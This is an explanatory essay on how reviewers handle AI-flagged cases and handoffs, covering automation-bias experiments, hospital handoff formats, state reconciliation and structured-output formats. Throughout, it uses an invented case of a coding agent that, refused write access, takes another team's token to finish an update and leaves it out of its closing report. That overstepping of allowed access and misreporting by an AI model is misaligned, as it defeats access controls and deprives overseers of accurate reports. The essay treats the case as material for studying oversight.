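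The notes differed more in curation than in completeness, which suggests that the machine chose its material less well than the doctors did. The reviewers saw little danger in that, perhaps because a ward doctor can skip irrelevant sentences but can't see what was left out. Doctors' notes had gaps too, and in 17 of the 150 ratings such a gap scored 3 for safety.

Automated measures gave the opposite ranking. Hartman and colleagues calculated how many two-word sequences each note shared with a reference version, and the machine's notes scored 0.322 against 0.088 for the doctors' notes. On a measure of how well the patient's file supported the text, the machine's notes scored 0.691 and the doctors' 0.456. The reference notes came from the same editing process as the model's training data, so the first result may largely reflect similar wording. Neither measure accounts for how much a missing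 fact matters to the patient. Anthropic's team said in 2025 that it was working on automated measures of summary quality, and it would face the same difficulty.

This study used a small version of Llama 2, which is old, and a current model would probably do better. The study also has weaknesses that favour the machine. Two of its authors worked for Abstractive Health, a company in the field, and the three doctors who scored the notes had helped to design the system and edit its training data. A hospital repeating the study could count faults separately for each part of the note, as Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, and then tell readers which parts to check.

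*Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which emergency staff reviewed machine-written handoff summaries and found omissions and mischaracterisations. It also cites a group of hospitals in Taiwan where a model drafts nurses' handover notes and a nurse must verify each one. A nurse who has just cared for the patient is well placed to do this because she knows what the note should contain, whereas the engineer in the invented case has no such knowledge of the agent's run.

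### Where each statement came from

When a summary names the source of each statement, the reader can weigh the statements accordingly. The coding agent's briefing, for example, might include three lines: the server refused the agent's account (server log); the agent could use any access it needed (engineer's message, step 40); the release team had not agreed to share its token (release team, by email). The engineer can see that a machine recorded the refusal and that two groups of people disagree about what the agent was permitted to do. A model asked for a smooth paragraph might have resolved that disagreement without telling her.

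Bishop and colleagues built a system that keeps track of sources in this way. To test it, they had 13 students play a computer game based loosely on nursing. Each player had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients in different rooms, with a distracting memory task in the middle. Nobody could finish. Players then had five minutes to write a report for whoever might take over. The game's log recorded movements, pickups and deliveries but not dialogue, so only the player knew what the patients had asked for.

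The system combines the log and the player's report in five steps:

1. It turns both into facts of fixed types, such as where a person is or what a patient needs. Rules do this for the log. For the report, a language model first rewrites the prose as short standard sentences.
2. It works out which facts concern the same person or thing, including vague references like "someone to the north".
3. It marks each fact as supported by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict. If the log puts Lily in room 1 and the player puts her in room 2, it keeps both versions.
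4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. "Lily needs medicine" goes once the log shows that she received it.
5. A language model writes the new report from what remains.

The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save the next player and how much its false statements would waste. The players' own reports saved a median of 159 units, and the reconciled reports saved 549. False statements wasted 136 units in the players' reports and 46 in the reconciled ones. When the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a summary directly from the log and the player's report, the summary saved about as much searching as the full system did but wasted 180 units, because the model repeated the players' mistakes and made up others.

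To compare the reports on one scale, the researchers added the searching that each report failed to save to three times the searching it wasted:

| Report | Median combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Player's own | 1,151 |
| Direct summary by GPT-4.1 mini | 773 |
| Reconciled, GPT-4.1 mini | 370 |
| From the log alone, GPT-4.1 mini | 275 |
| Reconciled, GPT-5.6-terra | 233 |
| Direct summary by GPT-5.6-terra | 203 |

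With the weaker model, reconciliation roughly halved the cost. With GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model from 2026, the direct summary did slightly better than the reconciled report and contained no more misinformation. So a company with a strong model can't count on reconciliation to reduce errors. A better reason to use it is that someone can inspect the intermediate facts afterwards, see where two sources disagreed and find out which one led to the error in the report.

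The log-only result also counts against the idea that more sources are better. Players' reports added useful facts missing from the log, but players also misremembered names and places in ways that couldn't be checked against it. When a false statement was penalized three times as heavily as a missing one, the log alone scored higher than the reconciled report. The researchers chose that weight by hand, and a lower one might reverse the ranking. A triage team that adds people's recollections to its records faces the same trade-off, and source labels would at least show the reviewer which statements rest on memory.

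A shorter version of the reconciled report included 52% of the available facts and a longer one 68%, yet both saved similar amounts of searching. The shorter version kept outstanding tasks and dropped completed ones, which the next player didn't need. But the system also discarded whatever didn't fit its types of fact, including most of the players' advice and lessons from experience, such as which rooms were worth checking. Advice and lessons made up an average of 35% of the clauses in players' reports, and the scoring gave no credit for them.

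Thirteen games is a small sample, and the game was an easier setting than most workplaces because its log was always correct, while real logs can be stale or wrong. A coding agent's log also mixes events with the agent's own explanations of them, so "the agent used the token because the task was urgent" would need a different label from "the agent used the token".

The final reports also left out the source information the system had collected. They were plain prose without source labels, so a room number that a player had misremembered looked the same as one from the log. Nobody resumed a game using the reports, so it is still unknown whether labels would have led the next player to double-check the right room.

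## Does seeing the machine's judgement change the reviewer's own?

The engineer in the invented case read "circumvention of access controls, high, 80%" before she opened any of the linked steps, and this may have influenced what she saw in them. Researchers usually measure such influence by showing people machine judgements that the researchers know are wrong and counting how often people accept them.

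### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for breast images, with the help of a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

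| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still got over half the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although the group is too small for a precise estimate. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the experiment.

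The table probably makes wrong suggestions look more harmful than they were, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with none. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been right 60% of the time, right suggestions would have raised that by 20 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulation rather than a working product.

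Researchers can also overestimate automation bias if they count every answer that matches a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scores trainee doctors this way, though some of them might have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a cleaner comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Experience protected these readers better than it protected the radiologists reading mammograms,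 but each study had so few readers that the difference could be due to chance.

A real system may also be wrong much less often than in 12 of 40 cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, or 0.2%. That total is low at least as much because the model was rarely wrong as because the pathologists were vigilant.

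### When a verdict does more good than harm

Suppose the machine is right in a share a of the cases that people review. Seeing its verdict raises their accuracy by g points when it is right and lowers it by h points when it is wrong. The average change is

ag − (1 − a)h,

which is positive only if a is greater than h / (g + h). A triage system that escalates its doubtful cases sends people the ones on which it is least reliable, so a can be low even if the machine is excellent overall.

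*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) examines systems in which an AI decides the clear cases itself and defers to a person on the doubtful ones. The AI in the study sorted photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti into those with animals and those without. It deferred on about 1% of them. Its own predictions were right for 57.7% of the deferred photographs, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

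Each of 198 online participants judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right about half of them.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Share they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder, though the study did not measure how long anyone spent. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People already agreed with the AI on most of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers.

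On these figures, showing the prediction would help only if the AI were right about more than 63% of the deferred photographs (8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7)). It was right about 57.7%, so showing its prediction would probably have done slight harm. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their exact results would hold for other data or for experts. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the rest of their results followed a somewhat different pattern.

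The same message, that the AI had abstained, had a worse effect on clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who saw the message missed significantly more cases, perhaps because they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was obviously wrong. A team that introduces such a message should therefore count misses and false alarms separately, because an average could hide an increase in the more harmful error.

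### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a wider range of displays at Google DeepMind. Reviewers checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement among valid runs as its confidence level.

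The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then checked doubtful sentences. One group had no assistance and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Some of the results for the 280 sentences were:

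| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse than without assistance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than without assistance | Worse than without assistance |
| Verdict alone | Better than without assistance | No significant change |
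| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. Raters could still use a good quotation when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The full output, with reasoning and a verdict, was more helpful when the AI was right but misled raters when the AI was wrong. On-screen warnings that the summary and evidence might be misleading did not prevent this.

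This seems to conflict with the true-or-false experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which people did best when they saw the AI's full probability. The choice of cases may explain the difference, because participants in that experiment judged every statement, including those the AI was confident about, whereas Jain and colleagues analysed only the sentences the AI was unsure about. A display that helps reviewers across a whole queue may therefore not suit the cases that a system escalates.

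In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, and unassisted accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences.

Practice may also explain part of an earlier gain. The combination of human and AI ratings reached 91.3% when people had the evidence and 89.3% when they didn't, but the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that had done more of this work. In the last round, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. This comparison is also rough, because the rounds had different numbers of ratings per sentence.

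### Advice that comes with sources

Doctors now receive advice from language models that cite guidelines and case reports. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

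Reviewers' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the machine's judgement. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No comparison group answered a second time without seeing the machine's judgement, so some of the improvement could come from thinking again.

Physicians changed their answers much more often when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

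These last figures rest on only 48 decisions. The physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, and those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources generously, despite being told to judge the two separately. The experiment therefore can't prove that the sources caused people to change their minds. But the pattern fits the DeepMind results, in which quotations led to over-reliance when shown with reasoning and a verdict, but not when shown alone.

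In this experiment, the physicians' larger problem was relying on the AI too little. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. They failed to adopt the AI's correct answer in 61 cases and gave up their own correct answer for the AI's mistake in 17. By the earlier formula, showing the AI's answers would have been worthwhile as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. Some hospitals may still worry more about the 17 cases, because those patients would have been better off if the doctor had worked alone.

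Other trials show people with AI falling short of what the two could achieve together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI's opinion came either before or after the doctor's. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

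### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

People in experiments know that no patient or family depends on their answer, but staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect leads to an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what these staff did when a fault in the county's software displayed wrong scores.

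The county introduced the software in August 2016. It uses records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. Staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or above, the screen also displays "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

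The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found a record. Most of the resulting errors in the score were small, but some were large. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

The software influenced staff decisions. Among calls whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, staff investigated 58% before they had the software and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not always follow the label, investigating 66% of the calls that displayed it and 57% of those that displayed it in error. Some of the calls labelled in error may still have deserved an investigation, since a small scoring error could push a fairly risky case over the threshold.

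Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. After investigation, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help. Outside the highest band, there was no similar sign that staff corrected scores that were too high.

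Besides seeing the score, the staff knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even if the software had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Anyone who gives weight to the call and the records will tend to depart from the score when it is wrong, so the staff could have done this without noticing any fault.

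De-Arteaga and colleagues were analysing past decisions, so they couldn't test which of these conditions mattered. They also wondered what would have happened if the screen had explained the score. Staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped looking at the records. New staff who have never worked without a score may be less able to override it. The engineer in the invented case is in a weaker position than the hotline staff if she reads only the briefing and the steps that the same system selected.

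### A score meant to influence radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening was designed so that the machine's judgement would affect the radiologists reading the mammograms. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial assigned 105,934 women at random either to this standard or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

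Radiologists could see the score from the start, in their work list and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious places on the image, but radiologists turned these marks on only after their own reading. They had instructions to recall women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues say they showed radiologists the score because they expected them to raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was very unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was fairly likely. The score was informative. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found six cancers among 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, and 208 among 2,875 that scored 10.

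*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
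|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower with AI. The uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced the rate, but it does make a large increase unlikely. The rate matters because only one radiologist, who expects to find nothing, reads a scan with a low score, and cancers missed there would show up as interval cancers.

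The radiologists also often overrode the score, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group despite their instructions. The score may have been easier to override than a suggested BI-RADS category because it gave a risk and left the radiologist to name the finding. The score was also far more informative than the suggested categories, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

Two non-randomised studies also found higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-supported screening raised detection in Denmark from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The German study described earlier found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

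MASAI tested the score, the marks and the change in the number of readers together. No group of radiologists worked with the score hidden, so nobody can tell from MASAI whether seeing it helped. The sixteen radiologists were mostly experienced, worked at one clinic and used one AI product. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could encourage over-reliance in later years.

### What each remedy costs

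Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's view prevents that view from influencing their first judgement, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues had all committed to an answer first and still made 23 harmful changes. Strategies for making people think harder also don't always work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial from 2014, before such AI advice existed, in which similar strategies failed to reduce biases in diagnosis.

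The main drawback of having reviewers judge without seeing the AI's result is the time it takes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send an examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but each examination still needed two radiologists, whereas the MASAI trial avoided most second readings.

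A less demanding version is to hide only part of the output until the reviewer has made up her mind, as MASAI did with the marks. The engineer could read the linked steps, record a severity and then see the system's. Her team would also learn how often the label changed her mind and in which direction. Her first judgement should stay out of the system's input, because *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what the clinician says can make the advice more accurate or more harmful.

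Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support for doubtful cases, but it helps less when the machine is right. In those cases, accuracy in the DeepMind experiment was 79% with evidence alone and 86% with the reasoning and verdict. Evidence also takes longer to read than a label and may stop helping once reviewers are skilled. Because the machine still chooses the evidence, hiding the verdict would not fix an omission like the one at step 40.

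Withholding the label in a triage queue doesn't fully hide the AI's judgement, because a reviewer can infer the severity from a case's position near the top. Experiments on what to show instead have also had mixed results. Telling people that the AI had deferred made the online participants more accurate but led clinicians to miss more cases. The MASAI radiologists did well when they could see the score, so a team that hides a reliable score may deprive its reviewers of useful information.

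Another common proposal, which Dratsch suggested in RSNA's press release, is to show the AI's confidence level with its verdict. In the DeepMind experiment, this combination led to over-reliance even though the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and was low for all of these sentences. A verdict alone did not lead to statistically significant over-reliance. The two results were too close to show that adding the confidence level made over-reliance worse, but they give no reason to think it protected reviewers.

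Planting known errors among real cases could keep reviewers alert, but none of these experiments tested this. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists began with ten correct suggestions. In the one by Bondi and colleagues, participants practised on ten images, one of which the AI got wrong. Neither experiment compared different kinds of practice, so they can't show whether seeing an early mistake makes people more careful.

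Planted errors are already useful for measurement, as in Anthropic's test of how many people would refuse a dangerous command. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, and the team can use that estimate when deciding which cases to escalate. But each planted case takes time away from a real one, and someone has to intercept the planted case before anyone acts on it.

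Planted errors could also teach reviewers to distrust an accurate system. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than they were. The dermatologists lost more correct answers by ignoring the AI than by following it, so extra suspicion might have made them less accurate. A fair test would mix planted errors with surprising judgements that the team knows to be right, and count how often reviewers reject each.

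## Should a handoff use fixed categories, free text or both?

The company with the coding agent could hand the same case to its engineer in several forms. The shortest is a row of labels: "Circumvention of access controls; high; 80%."

A handoff can also be a briefing with no labels, for example: "The agent's account had no permission to write to the test server. The agent searched configuration files, found a token belonging to another team's release tool and used it to finish the update. Its closing message did not mention the token."

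The fullest form puts the labels above that briefing, adds a step number to each sentence and ends with two short fields. The first gives the reason for escalation ("no sign that the token's owner agreed"), and the second lists what the system did not check ("the engineer's messages before step 283").

| What someone has to decide | Labels only | Briefing only | Labels, briefing, links and extra fields |
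|---|---|---|---|
| Which team takes the case | Software can decide | Someone has to read it first | Software can decide |
| Where it goes in the queue | Software can decide | Someone has to compare briefings | Software can decide |
| Whether to cancel a token today | No, since nothing mentions a token | Yes | Yes |
| Whether "high" is too severe | No | There is no label to correct, but she can see it was a test server | Yes |
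| Whether the events happened | No | Only by searching 412 steps | Yes, by opening the cited steps |
| Whether the agent had permission | No | No, and she may not think to ask | Not yet, but she knows which messages to read |
| How many such cases occurred this quarter | Yes, if the definitions held steady | Only after someone sorts the briefings | Yes, if the definitions held steady |

Only the fullest form would lead her to the instruction at step 40, and it would do so only because the system had not read that part of the log. If the system had read the instruction and misjudged it, the last field would have been blank.

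### The case for labels

Software can act on a label without interpreting it. For example, a rule can send every access-control case to the security team, and an auditor can check that rule by reading one line. Labels also let a manager notice, without reading all 52 records, that circumvention cases rose from 12 to 40 in a quarter.

A language model can now do much of this from prose. The company could keep only the briefings and have a model sort them whenever somebody wanted a count, even sorting last year's briefings by this year's definitions. But the model would still need a list of categories, so the company would only have postponed writing one. Routing also can't wait until the end of the quarter. And the briefings might lack a fact that a new definition depends on, which is a reason to keep the logs as well.

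Counts from fixed categories can be compared over time only if the definitions stay the same, so comparison is a weaker argument for fixed categories than it seems. Suppose agents get round access controls 50 times every quarter. In July the company creates a separate category for borrowed credentials, and 20 of that quarter's 50 cases go there. The old category drops to 30, although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

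Labels save little reading time compared with free text. The briefing above has about 40 words, which take about ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the engineer could read sixty like it in ten minutes. She spends far more time opening evidence, and labels save that time only if she trusts them enough to skip the evidence.

### The case for free text

Free text can describe harms that the writers of a fixed list of categories did not think of. Anthropic's hierarchical summaries, for example, caught attempts to buy components for explosives, which the list of harms did not mention. The system can also use free text to explain that a server held only test data, or that its judgement is uncertain because half the log is missing.

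Free text can hide a new kind of harm. If forty briefings each describe it differently, nobody may notice the pattern unless a person or a model reads them together. With fixed categories, forty cases labelled "other" would at least show up in the totals.

People who can choose what to include in a handoff also leave out things that a form would require. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* examined recordings of emergency doctors handing patients over to ward doctors. In the first 110 recordings, the emergency doctors gave a working diagnosis in 104 but stated how severe the illness was in only eight. A model may be more consistent than a busy doctor, especially if its instructions ask for severity every time, but such an instruction makes severity a required field, as it would be on a form.

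Doubt is what prose expresses best, but readers can easily miss it in the middle of a fluent paragraph. Putting doubt on a separate line would probably work better than putting it in a subordinate clause.

Labels and prose fail in different ways, so a record with both is worth the extra few seconds. Having both also helps the reviewer catch errors. If the label is "critical" but the briefing describes a harmless change on a test server, at least one of them is wrong.

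### Standard handoffs between doctors

The best evidence that a standard format helps comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of each shift. I-PASS, a format for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back. The format combines a severity label with free text and a check that the message arrived.

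*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) studied nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that introduced the I-PASS handoff programme for trainee doctors on children's wards. Researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions.

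| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the other rates fell simply because staff had become less thorough about recording problems.

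The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which is hard to attribute to a better handoff. Medication errors, the largest group, did not fall significantly.

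Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two, even though handoffs improved at all nine. One hospital had an unusually large drop, from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8. Across the other eight, the rate fell from 21.4 to 17.8, a reduction of 17%, compared with 23% across all nine.

Besides introducing a format, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior staff observe them and give feedback, and ran a campaign with posters to keep the programme in view. The researchers could not tell which of these mattered most, so a company that copied only the headings, which are the easiest part to adopt, might not get the same results.

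Later work gives stronger evidence that the I-PASS format improves what people pass on than that it improves outcomes for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handoffs. Over 18 months, eight of the nine elements they tracked improved, but readmissions and the other outcomes they measured did not change significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that whether more experienced doctors keep using the format still needs study.

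A format can also have little effect if nobody enforces it. The emergency doctors who rarely stated severity later adopted a standard format that included it. They then stated severity in 16 of 110 handoffs, up from eight, but the difference could be due to chance. Software can enforce a format by blocking any record with an empty field.

All these handoffs took place between people, who could usually ask each other questions. A doctor who has cared for a patient all day also knows things that aren't in the file. The evidence is therefore only a reason to think that fixed headings would prevent omissions in machine handoffs, and it can't show how many errors they would prevent.

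### Interpretations and bare facts

SBAR, another common hospital format, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The sender uses the last two headings to interpret the case and propose what to do. Air traffic controllers use lists that mostly cover facts. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* describes one of them, REST, which covers restrictions, equipment, situation and traffic. Another, PRAWNS, includes items such as air pressure and the runway in use.

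Clark, Stanton and Revell reviewed 19 handover strategies from medicine, aviation, energy and other risky work. Drawing on that review, Bishop and colleagues contrast SBAR, which conveys an overall view of the patient, with PRAWNS, which leaves air traffic controllers to work out what the facts mean.

The difference makes sense given what each receiver can see. The controller taking over sees the same radar picture and knows what a change of runway implies. A doctor on the telephone can't see the patient and needs the caller's judgement. The engineer is in between, because she understands the company's servers better than the model does but hasn't seen the run. She would benefit from both bare facts about the account, the server and the token, and an interpretation of how the 412 steps fit together.

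For doubtful cases, the DeepMind experiment supports giving reviewers facts, since they did better with quotations alone than with a verdict. A record in the air-traffic style might read: "Own account refused: yes. Token's owner: release team. Owner's agreement: none found. Server: test." The engineer would then decide whether this was circumvention.

The evidence for SBAR is mixed in quality. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* pooled 13 observational studies of communication skills and found a strong association, but reported a serious risk of bias and a strong suspicion that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. In a simulation described in *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, staff passed on more information with an eleven-part set of cards than with SBAR, in the same time. More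 headings therefore don't necessarily slow a handoff, at least in simulation.

### Does a fixed form make a model judge worse?

Triage software usually needs the model's answer in a format such as JSON, which pairs each value with the name of its field. A developer can ask for this format in the instructions or enforce it through constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format. Either approach could distract the model from the case.

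*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now old and found that format restrictions often reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of four names. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases for a patient, the models usually did about as well with a fixed format as with free text, and sometimes better.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the letters task, every response that GPT-3.5 gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to give its answer before it had done any reasoning.

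Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, found another cause in the study's prompts. One of them told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote better prompts and reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study. Structured answers scored 78%, 77% and 44%, against 77%, 73% and 41% for unstructured ones. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, and tested only one model, but the criticism of the prompts is easy to verify. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepts that the original study had major flaws but still concludes that fixed formats can hurt performance.

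Research in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Just asking for a format lowered the average reasoning score of each of the six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three of the four commercial models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average.

One of those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse in another test. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with JSON. The JSON form was long, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the model often reached its output limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini dropped 28 points even with enough room, so length can't explain every such loss. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing on the same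 problems. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls mainly because a model is asked for a fixed format or because that format is enforced. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three models, with enforcement lowering accuracy by 1.2 points on one and 25.3 on another. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues compared free and enforced output using the same prompts and expected formats, and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy. When a separate model extracted the answers from reasoning that six other models had already written, enforcement added about 3 to 6 points. Because results vary this much, a team should test its own model with its own form and check for answers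 cut short by the length limit.

The remedy is less disputed than the cause. If the model reasons freely and fills in the form afterwards, most of the loss disappears. In Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku from 54% to 82%, against 89% with no form. A model with a hidden scratchpad can do the same within one response. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes another one-pass method, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token and the program then enforces the format.

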